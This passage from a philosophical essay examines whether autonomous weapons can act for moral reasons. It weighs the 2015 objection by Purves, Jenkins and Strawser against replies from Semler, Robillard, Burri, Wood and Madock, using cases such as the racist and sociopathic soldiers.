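A year later, two of the three authors, Jenkins and Purves (2016), made a new argument centered on consciousness. In *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, they argue that programming artificial agents to make moral decisions reliably will be seriously difficult, whether or not those agents are conscious.

If the machines are not conscious, they may lack mental capacities that people need to make moral decisions, such as empathy. A soldier who imagines the terror of the family in a car may look for another way to stop the car. If the machines are more like us, this is less of a worry, but they may have moral standing, meaning that they matter morally for their own sake. It may then be wrong to create them to do our bidding.

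The second half of the dilemma is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to answer the 2015 objection by building a conscious weapon. Arkin's best reason for expecting machines to kill fewer civilians was that an army can accept losing the machines. An army could not treat a conscious weapon as mere equipment, and might wrong it by ordering it to wait while someone aimed a rocket at it. Madock describes a similar paradox. Any agent capable of human-level moral reasoning deserves full moral consideration, but autonomous weapons are useful largely because they don't deserve it. This is a reason not to build or use a conscious weapon, but it is no reason to expect the weapon to judge badly. Its judgment might still suffer if it came to fear for itself, as soldiers do.

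The first half is weaker. People may need empathy to notice that a family is terrified, but a machine might learn to detect this another way, as aircraft fly without flapping their wings. According to MINT Lab's *Moral Agency Without Consciousness*, the philosopher Jen Semler argues that an agent can act, have moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand morality without being conscious. If she is right, lack of consciousness does not rule out moral judgment, and the in-principle claim of 2015 loses its most likely support.

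Jenkins and Purves also make a weaker claim than the 2015 paper did, replacing "cannot exercise moral judgment" with "will be difficult to program to decide reliably". The weaker claim is more plausible, but better engineering could overturn it, a problem the 2015 argument was meant to avoid.

### If machines learn to judge well

If learning systems come to give good verdicts on whom a weapon may attack, even in cases that would defeat any list of rules, the anti-codifiability thesis could still be true, since the machines would not be using a list. But the thesis would no longer be a reason to expect more wrongful killings from machines than from soldiers.

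Even if a weapon could learn to imitate moral judgment that can't be written as rules, it would be hard to check. When a weapon follows a written rule, an inspector can read the rule and work out how the weapon would treat a deaf farmer. Without a complete set of rules to read, the inspector can only test cases, and a weapon that judges ten thousand of them correctly could still make a disastrous mistake in the next village. Nobody can read a soldier's judgment either, but commanders share a human upbringing with their soldiers and have some idea of where they are likely to go wrong.

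It would also be hard to say what counts as a good verdict. Engineers can check whether a weapon correctly recognised a launcher, but they have no comparable way to check whether six civilian deaths were excessive. If they train the weapon on the judgments of a panel of officers, a high score shows only that it agrees with those officers, who may be too willing to accept the deaths of foreigners. Outsiders could at least dispute written principles, but they may struggle even to find any prejudice in a million examples labelled by the officers.

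Purves and colleagues admitted that it is at least possible for a machine to match human moral judgment, but found this troubling for a different reason. If a machine could be an excellent moral agent by itself, we might be required to hand over all our moral decisions to it, not only those about killing. They noted that some philosophers regard personal autonomy as too important to give up even for enormous benefits. However, soldiers already give up much of their autonomy when they follow orders, and the person in the weapon's sights has no say in who decides. It matters a great deal to that person whether the decision is correct. The second objection of 2015 depends on a further question, which is whether a machine that decides correctly is also acting for a moral reason.

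## Whether a machine acts for reasons, and whose act its killing is

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser hold that a machine never acts for a moral reason because it never acts for any reason. As Burri (2018) summarises their argument in *What Is the Moral Problem with Killer Robots?*, acting for a reason requires a belief, a desire or some similar attitude, and nothing that runs on algorithms can have such an attitude. Sparrow (2007), who argued for the responsibility gap in *Killer Robots*, instead assumed that intelligent weapons would have beliefs, desires and values, at least in inverted commas.

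Madock thinks the claim is strictly incorrect, since machines will have reasons for their decisions, even if those reasons are hard to discover and unlike ours. But "reason" has two meanings. The reason a bridge fell may be that its bolts had rusted, yet the bridge did not act for a reason. Engineers might find that a weapon fired because of a shadow on its lens, which would explain the shot without justifying it. Purves and colleagues mean the kind of reason a soldier has when she fires because a man is about to throw a grenade.

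Arandjelović, in *A Case for ‘Killer Robots’*, complains that the 2015 paper dismisses the possibility of machines having such reasons with almost no argument. For him, a reason is just a representation of knowledge that moves an agent to act, and it makes no difference whether the representation consists of connections between brain cells or numbers in an artificial network. He may well be right that the material is irrelevant. But his definition nearly includes a thermostat, in which a bent strip of metal represents the temperature and turns on the heating. An account of acting for a reason has to explain what the soldier has and the thermostat lacks, and the 2015 paper draws on three such accounts.

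### Davidson, Scanlon and Schroeder

Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that people act for a reason when a desire and a belief together cause what they do. For example, a guard acts for a reason if he shoots a man because he wants to protect a checkpoint and believes the man is about to fire a rocket at it. If the guard had the same desire and belief but shot out of hatred, he had a good reason to shoot but did not act for it. Davidson later added that the desire and belief must cause the act in the right way. He imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. This thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. The climber's desire and belief caused the other man to fall, but the climber did not drop him for a reason.

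To act for reasons, a weapon guarding the checkpoint would need states that function as beliefs and desires, and it seems to have something like them. Its software has classified the object as a launcher and has the goal of protecting the checkpoint, and together these cause the weapon to fire in the way its designers intended. Many philosophers define a belief by its function, which is to respond to evidence and combine with desires to produce action. On their view, a state that fully performed this function would be a belief, whatever it was made of.

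Davidson himself was more demanding. He thought that nobody could have one belief without many others, and that only creatures with language have beliefs. To believe that a man has surrendered, one must also believe many things about people, fighting and captivity. The narrow weapons that Purves and colleagues had in mind would almost certainly fail this test. A weapon built around a language model would be harder to rule out, because it could answer many questions about captivity.

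Purves and colleagues cite T. M. Scanlon for the view that taking something as a reason consists of having a belief-like attitude about what counts in favour of an act. To take a man's surrender as a reason not to shoot him, a guard must then both notice that he has surrendered and take his surrender to count against shooting him.

Software that subtracts a hundred points from the case for firing whenever it detects a surrender does something similar. But people can question their judgments about reasons. If a comrade tells the guard that surrender no longer counts because the enemy has been killing prisoners, she can consider the argument and reject it. The software's deduction stays at a hundred points until an engineer changes it. A functional equivalent of Scanlon's attitude would have to be open to argument and control when the weapon fires. A language model that wrote well about surrender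 would not qualify if a separate program decided when to fire.

An army may find it useful for a weapon to have something closer to Scanlon's attitude. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that robots able to tell combatants from noncombatants will still err, and that a useful one must respond appropriately when people blame it. Suppose a weapon shot a deaf farmer who could not hear its warning. If blame led it to allow for deaf people, and also for people who did not know the language of the warning, it would have revised something like a view about reasons. The army would have to make sure that the enemy could not persuade it to make other revisions.

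Mark Schroeder's account gives attention a larger role. People take as reasons considerations about how to achieve their ends, and these considerations strike them with "a certain kind of salience", meaning that people find themselves thinking about them. A guard who dreads killing an innocent person keeps finding herself looking at how the farmer is holding his pipe. A machine would need ends, and the facts that bear on those ends would have to stand out to it. Plenty of software already meets this second condition if standing out means having more influence on what the system does next, but no unconscious machine meets it if standing out means coming before a conscious mind. Purves and colleagues read Schroeder as requiring that one hold a consideration before one's mind, and they deny that artificial intelligence can do so.

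Each account can therefore be read so that some possible machine would satisfy it. None of the three definitions refers to consciousness, so anyone who wants to exclude unconscious machines needs a further argument.

### Beliefs and desires without experience

Jen Semler argues in *Moral Agency Without Consciousness* that no such argument succeeds. In one of her examples, her friend Kaitlyn believes that Switzerland is a country and so packs her passport, but there is nothing it feels like to hold that belief. Desires are a harder case, because wanting something often feels like something. Yet in another example, Thea wants a marker so that she can write on a whiteboard, and she can have this desire without feeling it. If beliefs and desires do not require feelings, an unconscious agent could believe that helping a stranger is right, want to do what is right, and help for that reason. Semler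 concludes that it would be acting for a moral reason.

One could reply that Kaitlyn and Thea are conscious people. Perhaps Kaitlyn's unfelt belief counts as a belief only because she could bring it to mind, in which case a creature that never experienced anything would have no beliefs. Semler answers that none of the most popular theories of belief includes this condition. That does not prove the condition wrong, but those who want to add it have to argue for it. Semler notes that two of the three philosophers who wrote the 2015 paper later claimed, in a paper with Brian Talbot, that robots cannot act for reasons because they are not conscious, but she finds no explanation of why consciousness should be necessary.

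Another objection is that a moral agent must feel the pull of moral reasons. Semler grants that feelings help people notice what matters and act quickly. But people also make moral decisions coolly, and sometimes have to act against a strong feeling. A medic who treats a wounded enemy he hates is responding to the man's injury, even if none of his feelings move him to help.

Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, argues that existing machines have no beliefs or desires on any of the main theories, and so do not act. Some of her evidence is already out of date, such as the observation that language models struggled to use tools like calculators. Her argument about the difference between acting for a reason and acting for a moral reason is more durable.

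She develops it in reply to the philosopher Patrick Butlin, who believes that some systems that learn by trial and reward act for reasons without having desires. Semler illustrates such learning with Brent, who shakes the branches of palm trees and learns that one branch always drops three coconuts and another five. A simple system repeats actions that have been rewarded. A more sophisticated one builds a model of what each action would lead to and searches several steps ahead for the largest total reward. Butlin holds that the facts in this model are the system's reasons, because they count in favour of certain actions given its goal.

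Semler replies that even if Butlin is right, these are not moral reasons. A chatbot trained on people's ratings refuses to write something sexist because people would rate the refusal highly, and if they had preferred sexist answers, it would have produced those. It tracks human approval, which only sometimes coincides with what is right. A weapon trained on officers' ratings would have the same defect. It would spare people who surrender because officers approve of that, much as Kant's merchant is honest because honesty is good for business.

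This is a strong argument about a system that aims at approval, but training by approval need not produce such a system. Children learn to be kind partly because adults praise them for it, and some of them would have grown up cruel if the adults had praised cruelty. We still don't say that every kind adult is merely seeking praise, because what matters is what the adult responds to now. Engineers could investigate what a trained weapon responds to by finding cases in which the officers had rated a surrender wrongly. A weapon that had learned to predict the officers' ratings would repeat their mistake, while one that had learned to detect surrender might not.

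### "No killer robots, just us"

The family of a man killed by an autonomous weapon may find it irrelevant whether a machine could act for a reason. People designed the weapon, bought it and sent it to his village, so perhaps the killing was their act.

Robillard (2017), in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, argues that if an autonomous weapon is an agent in the morally relevant sense, it bears responsibility in proportion to its autonomy. Otherwise, responsibility falls on the people involved, according to what they knew or should have known and whether they could have acted differently. Harm that nobody could have foreseen is then an accident, like any other unforeseeable equipment failure. He thinks autonomous weapons probably aren't agents in this sense, and that there are therefore "no killer robots, just us". *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, the longer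 version of his argument, is directed at Purves and colleagues as well as at Sparrow.

Robillard compares the weapon to a social institution. He sees no moral difference between running a set of decision procedures as software and having an office full of workers carry them out. In such an office, one clerk might compare a photograph with a list of vehicles, another check a map for schools, and a third stamp the form that launches a missile. Nobody would say that the office building had killed someone, or complain that it had no moral reasons.

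But the comparison overlooks that any of the clerks could refuse to stamp the form, which a line of code cannot do. *What's so bad about killer robots* (2016) agrees with Robillard that these weapons are best seen as carrying out their programmers' targeting decisions, but still objects to them because they replace human agency in war. The American snipers who let the girl with the goats go were also there to carry out other people's decisions, and an army that replaces such soldiers with machines loses the chance that someone will decline to shoot.

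Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, also regards the weapon as a sophisticated tool, and argues that commanders are already responsible for more than they order or foresee. His example is Steven Green, an American private in Iraq. Green and three comrades took part in the rape and murder of a fourteen-year-old girl, and Green killed her parents and sister. He had told his battalion commander and a psychiatrist that he wanted to kill Iraqis. On a screening form that asked about his interests, he wrote "None other than killing Iraqis". Schieman holds that the leaders who let him keep serving share the blame, even though they did not know of the family he would kill.

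This is a good answer to Sparrow's worry about a responsibility gap, but a weaker one to Purves and colleagues. Green's leaders were to blame for failing to stop him, but they did not kill the family, for good reasons or bad ones. Meeting Purves and colleagues' 2015 objection requires that somebody killed for the right reasons, not only that somebody is responsible for each killing.

### A commander's reasons and the unforeseen victim

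Burri offers a way for a commander to do this. In a passage Arandjelović quotes, she argues that autonomous weapons don't have to be "morally sophisticated deliberators" to inflict almost exclusively permissible harm. A conscientious officer can send them only to places where they can recognise conditions sufficient to make an attack permissible.

A crude weapon that recognises only tanks will miss most of the people and things that an army may lawfully attack. But if an enemy column has to cross an uninhabited stretch of desert, the fact that something is a tank may be sufficient to justify attacking it. The officer supplies the moral judgment by choosing to use the weapon there. Arandjelović accepts this reply but finds it needlessly limiting, since he sees no reason to hold machines to a standard of judgment that people don't meet.

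The officer doesn't know that the crew of the fourth tank exist, but her reasons can still apply to them. A health minister who orders a vaccine for every child in the country acts for the sake of a child born the next day in a village she has never heard of. The vaccine protects that child exactly as the minister intended. Similarly, the officer sent the weapon to stop anyone attacking across the desert, and the crew of the fourth tank are doing so. For more than a century, artillery crews have likewise killed people they never saw.

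Her reasons can also fail to apply. If the crew of the fifth tank climb out and raise their hands, the weapon might still destroy the tank and kill them. They would die in a place she chose and within a vehicle's length of a target she approved, but the fact that justified attacking them would no longer be true, so nobody would have a good reason to kill them.

A longer and vaguer mission creates a different problem. Another commander sends a far more capable weapon into a city for a week, with orders to attack any legitimate target. On the third day it kills a woman on a balcony who has been directing mortar fire by telephone. Two children are playing in the room behind her. The attack may have been permissible, and the commander can say that he wanted legitimate targets attacked and that she was one. But he never considered whether someone may attack a spotter with children a few metres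 away. His reason covers her only because it covers anyone who turns out to be a legitimate target, and he made no judgement about whether a person in her situation is one.

How far a commander's reasons extend therefore depends on how much he has decided in advance. If he has worked out which people may be attacked and the weapon only has to find them, each killing can be his act, done for his reasons. If he leaves the weapon to determine who may be attacked, nobody has made that part of the decision for a reason, unless the weapon has. Dombrovszki suggests that it is enough for commanders to give their orders with the right intention. That is plausible for the desert, but in the city a good intention does very little to settle who may be attacked. Garry Young's *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* also considers whether a weapon's behaviour directly expresses its commanders'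 reasons.

Burri's reply works best for simple weapons like the Harpy. Purves and colleagues had more sophisticated weapons in mind. An officer who followed Burri's advice would send one of these to the city only if she had already worked out which attacks there would be permissible.

### Tool or agent

Robillard's choice between agent and non-agent creates a dilemma for the 2015 objection. If the weapon is a tool, it has no reasons, but neither does a missile, and nobody objects to missiles on that ground. If the weapon is an agent, its lack of reasons would be disturbing, but whatever persuades us that it is an agent is also evidence that it has reasons. Robillard complains that the debate treats the weapon as a "weird moral chimera" that is enough of an agent to be a killer but not to have reasons for killing.

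The clever landmine, which the 2015 paper describes as choosing whom to kill, illustrates the difficulty. The mine may choose only in the sense that a sieve chooses which stones to let through, and that kind of choice seems to need no reasons. But if it chooses as a soldier does, it is hard to see how it could do so for no reason at all.

In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow notes a similar difficulty about respect for the enemy. He says the strongest argument that autonomous weapons are disrespectful assumes that the robot itself does the killing. If the robot is only the means by which people kill, the argument has to rely on what a society conventionally regards as respectful.

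One could defend the 2015 paper's objection by giving up the claim that machines have no reasons at all. A wolf that picks out the slowest deer arguably does so for a reason, but not a moral one. If Butlin is right, some machines also act for reasons that aren't moral. The objection can allow this, since it requires only that machines lack moral reasons, but it becomes less secure. Once a machine can have some reasons, only a detailed account of moral reasons, or a limit on what machines can learn, would show that it could never have moral ones.

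They could also treat the weapon as a tool and object to what people do with it. Semler describes an executive, Camilla, who has to dismiss one of two employees. There is a right answer, but she is short of time. She could toss a coin, ask her assistant manager, or use an AI system which, Semler stipulates, is as reliable as the assistant. Tossing the coin would be wrong, although the coin is not an agent and nobody would criticise it. So it can be wrong to let a thing without reasons settle a question. People let an autonomous weapon settle whom to attack, whereas somebody has already settled that before launching a missile.

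The coin is also unreliable, which is enough to explain why Camilla shouldn't use it. Semler thinks it would be wrong to use the reliable AI system too, because dismissing someone should be a moral action and the system would turn it into mere behaviour, like the weather. In Semler's view, a person whom the system wrongly selects is like someone knocked over by the wind, who has been harmed but not wronged. They have no complaint to make, whereas someone knocked over by a passer-by can demand an apology.

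That seems to overstate the loss. Camilla decided to use the system and act on its output, so the employee can complain to her, just as a farmer's family can complain to the officer who sent a weapon to their valley. People also willingly use reliable instruments to decide other serious matters. A blood test may determine who has an operation, and patients don't mind that the test has no reasons. The doctors have already decided that everyone with the disease should have the operation, so the only remaining question is who has the disease.

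This version of the objection depends on whether the weapon settles questions of fact or moral questions. Burri's officer in the desert uses her weapon to settle a question of fact, as one might use a blood test. The commander in the city leaves moral questions open, and the weapon settles them each time it fires or holds fire. Purves and colleagues can object to what he does without claiming that the weapon is an agent. But they would then be criticising a kind of order, and an army could meet the criticism by giving narrower orders.

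### If machines acted for moral reasons

If the AI system were a moral agent like the assistant manager, Semler's objection to Camilla would largely disappear, but Purves and colleagues' worry that we might have to hand over all our moral decisions would remain.

MacIntosh (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, defends letting machines formulate, administer and enforce the law, including by implication the law of war. In his subtitle, he claims that the values behind the rule of law require its automation. Law is perhaps the easiest part of life to hand over to machines, because people already want officials to apply it the same way to everyone, whatever the officials feel.

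People need not let a machine decide for them just because it is a better moral judge. Most of us know someone wiser than we are, and we ask that person's advice but still make our own decisions. People who did whatever an excellent machine advised, simply because it advised it, would become moral conformists. So anyone who thinks, as the authors do, that acting for the right reasons matters has a reason not to hand every decision to a machine.

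Madock's paradox about moral reasoning and usefulness, which he calls the utility-permissibility paradox, has four premises:

1. It is permissible to deploy an autonomous weapon only if one can hold the weapon itself responsible.
2. Only something capable of human-level moral reasoning can be responsible.
3. Any agent capable of human-level moral reasoning deserves full moral consideration.
4. An autonomous weapon is useful because it can carry out complex tasks without deserving that consideration.

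Strictly speaking, these claims can all be true, although Madock says they cannot. But together they imply that a weapon capable of being responsible would lack what made it useful. An army that deployed it would owe it what it owes a soldier, so the army might as well send a soldier.

The first premise comes from Sparrow, and Schieman and Robillard both reject it because they think it is enough to hold people responsible. The third is also open to doubt. Sparrow thought that nobody could punish a machine unless it could suffer, and something that can suffer plainly deserves consideration. But if Semler is right that an agent can respond to moral reasons without being conscious, there could be a weapon that reasoned as well as a soldier and felt nothing. Whether an army would owe it anything depends on whether moral consideration is due to those who can suffer or those who can reason morally.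 Robillard leans towards the second answer, and warns that if such weapons were agents, it could be seriously wrong to switch them off, reprogram them or have them fight our wars.

Burri doubts that a weapon with its own goals and desires would feel nothing, and asks why it wouldn't suffer when something thwarted them. Arandjelović finds it hard to believe that she means this, because someone who did would be far more troubled about building one. His remark doesn't show that she is wrong about suffering, but if she is right, that suffering would be a serious objection to building such weapons.

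Madock's fourth premise leaves out other ways of being useful. Armies owe a great deal to human soldiers and still find them useful. A machine with a soldier's moral standing might still see through smoke and shoot straighter than any person. The army would no longer be free to sacrifice it and would have to let it refuse unlawful orders. The army might also need the machine's consent to fight. But if engineers had designed the machine to want to fight, its consent would be poor evidence that the army was treating it fairly.

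## The racist soldier and the sociopathic soldier

The weapons that Purves, Jenkins and Strawser had in mind in 2015 do not act for moral reasons, though some later machine might. To object to the weapons on this ground, they have to show that acting without moral reasons matters even when a weapon attacks only legitimate targets. They try to do so by describing two human soldiers who follow all the rules of war, but whom an army should still be reluctant to send to fight.

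As Madock retells the first case, a soldier fights in a just war, such as a war of self-defence, because he hates the enemy's race. He kills scores of enemy soldiers out of hatred, though all of them are legitimate targets. A better soldier would kill them from a sense of duty and regret having to do it.

The sociopathic soldier hates nobody and follows the same rules, but killing people does not trouble him. Some research suggests that people like him cannot appreciate moral reasons, while other research suggests that they recognise what is right but don't care. Purves and colleagues assume that he cannot appreciate moral reasons, which makes him more like a machine.

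The sociopathic soldier lacks only moral reasons. He has other reasons for what he does, such as his pay or the hope of promotion, and he does not kill indiscriminately, so Madock's description of the sociopath as killing "indiscriminately without any reason" does not fit him. A soldier who killed indiscriminately would break the rule of distinction, and the harm to his victims would be reason enough to keep him out of the war.

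The argument has five steps:

1. It would be wrong to deploy the racist soldier, although he obeys the rules of war.
2. The best explanation is that he acts for the wrong reasons.
3. It would also be objectionable to deploy the sociopathic soldier, and the best explanation is that he does not act for the right reasons.
4. An autonomous weapon is like the sociopathic soldier, because it would also decide whom to kill without acting for the right reasons.
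5. Therefore, it is pro tanto wrong to deploy an autonomous weapon to make such decisions.

The sociopath links the racist to the machine. A machine doesn't hate anyone, so the racist alone could show only that hatred is objectionable.

### What is wrong with sending the racist

Suppose the racist soldier is the only gunner left to defend a town from an invading column. Few people would leave the town undefended because of his motives. Step 1 is therefore true only pro tanto, but that is enough for the argument's conclusion. If an equally skilled gunner who simply wanted to protect the town were available, nearly everyone would send her instead.

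The authors explain this preference by the racist's reasons for acting, but there are other explanations, such as the danger he poses. He may obey the rules only while his sergeant is watching, so an army that relies on him risks prisoners' lives. Steven Green, an American private who told his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis, later murdered a family. A racist can also do harm without breaking a rule. His comrades may pick up his attitudes, and enemy soldiers who hear about him may fight to the death because they are afraid to surrender.

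Purves and colleagues stipulate that their soldier obeys the rules. But people who imagine such a man tend to imagine the danger as well, and the stipulation may not remove their unease.

What the racist gunner would do in other circumstances also matters. *Intention and Genocide* (Kamm, 2025) considers how a counterfactual test might help determine whether someone acted with genocidal intent in an act that was also part of a military defence. A similar test would ask whether the gunner would keep shooting after a ceasefire, when killing the invaders no longer protected the town. If he would, he is a threat to people whom nobody may attack. If he would stop at once but would never have fought invaders of his own race, the army can't rely on him on another front. In both cases his hatred gives the army a practical reason to prefer someone else.

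Such tests can fail when a man has two motives, each strong enough by itself to make him fire. If the gunner both hates the invaders and loves the town, imagining him without the hatred does not change what he does, yet the hatred may still be one of his reasons for firing.

### Racism as official policy

Purves and colleagues think a soldier's motives matter, though some people hold that only the state's reasons count because he fights as its agent. They point out that we still care about a police officer's intentions when she is carrying out her official duties. An officer who arrests a suspect because she enjoys humiliating him is open to criticism, even if the arrest is lawful.

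They also offer a variant for anyone who is not persuaded. They suggest imagining a state, such as the slaveholding Confederacy in the American Civil War, that deploys racist soldiers as official policy. The state has now endorsed the soldiers' motives, so nobody can dismiss them as private. They conclude that even people who care only about the state's reasons should be alarmed by autonomous weapons, since their use could also become official policy.

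But a state can adopt the same policy for different reasons. Suppose one state recruits racists because it wants the enemy's race to suffer. A second recruits whoever does best on the shooting range, and most of them happen to be racists. The first state has a vile reason of its own, whereas the second is at worst callous about the kind of people it sends. An army that buys autonomous weapons because they kill fewer civilians is more like the second state. Most of what makes the variant horrifying is the first state's reason.

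Their related point about sociopaths is more convincing. Real armies already contain some sociopaths, because it is often hard to screen them out. They find this regrettable, but see an important difference between foreseeing that a few will get in and choosing to send large numbers of them to fight. An army that adopts autonomous weapons is also making a choice, so it can't excuse the weapons' lack of moral reasons as unavoidable. But this doesn't show that the army needs an excuse for using them.

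### The soldier who is unmoved

People disagree more about the sociopathic soldier than about the racist one. Some will find a gunner who defends the bridge because it is his job, and then sleeps soundly, chilling, and others will find him professional.

Purves and colleagues compare the unease the sociopathic soldier causes to the philosopher Bernard Williams's objection to utilitarianism. In Williams's example, a traveller called Jim comes across soldiers who are about to shoot twenty villagers. Their captain offers to release nineteen if Jim will shoot one. Williams thought utilitarians were probably right that Jim should do it. Purves and colleagues read him as objecting that utilitarians treat the answer as obvious. The sociopath would also find it obvious, and would shoot the villager, hand back the gun and continue his journey.

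This describes well what is disturbing about the sociopath, but it gives little support to the argument. If Jim ought to shoot, a sociopath who shoots in his place also does what he ought to do. He saves the same nineteen people, though we may think much less of him for shooting so lightly.

Some of the unease may come from what the sociopath would do. Even a soldier who obeys the rules of war has a lot of discretion, because the rules permit some killings that a decent person would avoid. The American snipers in Afghanistan could lawfully have shot the girl with the goats, but they let her go. A sociopath in their position might have shot her because it was the easiest way to keep the team hidden. So even if we stipulate that he obeys the rules, he may kill people a good soldier would spare, and an army may prefer the good soldier because it wants fewer people to die.

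Purves and colleagues acknowledge that the sociopath even has an advantage, because he will not suffer afterwards from having made terrible choices. A machine would share this advantage. In 2014, Strawser and Michael Robillard had argued that a society can exploit soldiers by imposing hard moral choices on people who are not properly equipped for them. Purves and colleagues conclude that society has a greater duty to recruit people who can cope with such choices, though one might instead conclude that it is kinder to send someone who never notices that a choice is hard.

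### Wood on good agents and good acts

Wood (2018), in *Deploying Racist Soldiers*, replies that the argument confuses what makes an agent good with what makes an act good. On this view, the racist gunner at the bridge may be a bad man who does the right thing each time he fires. Wood also thinks that the main thrust of the 2015 argument undermines its conclusion. This may be because the argument stipulates that the rules allow every shot the racist fires, which comes close to describing a long series of right acts.

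Wood thinks that people's reasons matter when they decide to go to war or to kill, but only because those reasons significantly affect how they act. He could therefore agree that an army should keep the racist away from the bridge because the racist might shoot the prisoners.

However, he concludes that the morality of acts in war is at core only about outcomes, which is more than his reply requires. Someone could think it wrong to shoot a prisoner even to save two others, and so care about more than outcomes, while still denying that the shooter's motive makes any difference.

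The stronger claim also has trouble with some cases. Suppose a commander can take a hill by shelling either of two trenches. Each holds ten enemy soldiers, and both attacks would be lawful and equally useful. He chooses one trench because its conscripts belong to a minority he despises. Ten people would die either way, but these ten seem to have a complaint that the others would not have had, much as a job applicant does if an employer uses race to decide between two equally good candidates. Wood can correctly reply that the commander's hatred changed what he did, but it did not make the outcome worse, at least if we count only the dead.

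This is a reason to doubt that motives matter only because they affect outcomes, but it is a weak objection to autonomous weapons. A weapon that shelled the nearer trench because it was nearer would give nobody grounds for the same complaint. A weapon that had learned a prejudice from its training data might, although engineers could look for the prejudice and correct it.

### The same shots, for certain

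To separate motives from conduct, suppose three gunners are available for the bridge: a decent woman who wants to protect the town, the racist and the sociopath. The commander knows for certain that each would fire the same shots tomorrow and spare the same people, including some whom the rules would let them kill. Nobody else will ever find out why they fired, and all three will leave the army the day after.

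Most of the reasons for rejecting the racist no longer apply. He will not shoot a prisoner, corrupt his comrades or frighten the enemy out of surrendering. The remaining reason is a reluctance to give him the chance he wants to enjoy killing people because of their race. That seems a good enough reason to send the decent gunner if she is just as effective, but nobody would think it a disaster for the town if he were sent instead.

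There is even less to object to in the sociopath's case. He will not regret a killing, but if somebody ought to regret even a justified one, the commander and the people of the town can. Holding the gunners' conduct fixed does not settle whether the army owes the invaders themselves a gunner with better motives, because that question is about respect for the people it kills.

It is hard to hold the racist's conduct fixed more completely than this without changing his motive. Holton points out that acting for a reason normally requires that one would have acted differently without it. Suppose the racist would fire the same shots in every possible situation, whatever race the invaders were. Then, unless his hatred is a backup motive, he fires for some other reason and merely happens to hate the people he kills. If hatred does move him, it must affect his conduct somewhere, perhaps in which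 war he volunteers for or how long he stays at his post. So the case can hold his conduct fixed for one day at the bridge but not for his whole life, and some of the distaste for him may be a reaction to how he acts the rest of the time.

### Is having no moral reason as bad as having a vile one?

The racist treats a man's race as a reason to kill him. The sociopath does not make that error, but he fails to see the man's life as a reason to spare him. The step from the racist to the sociopath depends on these faults being alike, or at least on the sociopath's fault being bad enough to support an objection by itself.

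Two judges might each impose the sentence the law requires, one with relish because he despises the defendant's people, the other by looking it up in a table while his mind is elsewhere. A defendant who found out would be furious with the first judge and might be disappointed in the second. If a computer had produced the same sentence from the same table, he might wish that a person had heard his case, but he would hardly feel insulted by the computer. The unease weakens from one case to the next, which suggests that most of the unease about the first judge comes from his hatred.

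Two of the 2015 authors later conceded part of this. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins say that the objection "cuts both ways", because a machine that cannot act for the right reasons cannot act for the wrong ones either. If most soldiers killed from evil motives, they write, a concern about motives would require us to welcome the machines. Garry Young's *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* develops this idea by comparing the weapons with ordinary troops.

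Skerker and colleagues nevertheless think that a machine is in a worse position than a sociopath to appreciate the value of human life. A sociopath at least values his own life, though he can't extend this concern to others. A machine, in their view, can neither fear death nor enjoy being alive, so it has no concern for its own life that it could extend to others.

But having less of something isn't always worse. A stone sees less than a blind man, but nobody thinks it has lost anything. The sociopath disturbs us partly because we expect human beings to care about each other, which we don't expect of a gun.

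The authors could answer that they are judging how the decision to kill was made, and that it is bad to leave such a decision to anything that cannot understand what is at stake. This may be right, but the example of the sociopathic soldier supports it only if our unease is about his decisions. If our unease is about the soldier himself, as Wood's distinction suggests, the example gives us no reason to expect the same problem with a machine.

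The later paper avoids some of these difficulties by changing the argument to require only the capacity to act for moral reasons, whether or not a soldier uses it. A bigot who can see that his enemy's life has value, and who kills out of hatred anyway, has this capacity, so he is no longer an example of what is wrong with machines. The sociopath still is, and Skerker and colleagues also mention armies of trained dogs and of children. Their new argument depends on what soldiers owe each other, so it no longer needs the claim that soldiers must act for the right reasons each time they kill.

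### Comparing a weapon with a soldier

The comparison in step 4 may be a mistake. Wood, in *The Problem with Killer Robots*, complains that phrases like "robot warriors" lead people to ask what they would require of a human soldier doing the same job. The law has separate rules for soldiers and for weapons. For example, soldiers must refuse plainly unlawful orders, and weapons must not be of a kind that causes unnecessary suffering. Wood accepts that the rules for combatants might one day suit some more agent-like machine, but he regards current and near-future autonomous weapons as only weapons. On this view, comparing them with a sociopath makes no sense because, like grenades, they can't be expected to be moved by killing.

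The complaint is fair when a commander has already settled which targets a weapon may attack, as in the empty desert where every tank is an enemy tank. It is less persuasive when either a soldier or a machine could fill a post that involves deciding which people on a crowded street are legitimate targets. The army then has to compare the two, however they are classified in law. Step 4 also requires only one similarity between them, that neither makes the decision for moral reasons.

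Even if the comparison is legitimate, the objection may fail. Burri denies that a targeting decision is always morally flawed simply because a machine made it. This contradicts even the 2015 paper's pro tanto claim.

In a short article in *Res Publica*, Simpson calls an argument with a stronger conclusion unsound. That argument concludes that deploying autonomous weapons would be impermissible even if they made moral decisions as good as ours. The example of the last gunner is enough to answer an absolute prohibition, because if it can be permissible to send the racist to save a town, his case cannot show that sending a machine is always impermissible. The pro tanto version already allows that other considerations can outweigh the objection, so a critic has to show that one of its steps fails. The doubts about steps 2 and 3 are more useful for that.

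### Madock's war without soldiers

Madock uses his imagined war between machines to derive a contradiction from the objection. He compares the war to a duel between champions, whose result both sides accept. The machines keep the rules of war, and the winner does not go on to tyrannise the loser. His argument then runs as follows:

1. Assume that nations fight this ideal war.
2. Assume that the objection about reasons is correct.
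3. A war without death is permissible.
4. So the ideal war is permissible.
5. The ideal war involves deploying autonomous weapons.
6. According to the objection, deploying them is impermissible, because they cannot act for the right reasons.
7. So the ideal war is impermissible.

Steps 4 and 7 contradict each other, so at least one assumption must be false. Madock expects defenders of the objection to reject the first assumption because no nation is likely to fight such a war. But his argument only requires the war to be logically possible, which it is, so he rejects the second assumption.

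One could question step 3, because two governments that use a battle between machines to settle who gets a province may wrong the people who live there, even if nobody dies. Madock rules this out by assuming that the war involves no other injustice. A defender of an absolute ban might object that he has assumed without argument that the machines' lack of reasons is harmless, but would then have to believe that it is wrong for unoccupied machines to wreck each other in an empty desert, which is hard to take seriously.

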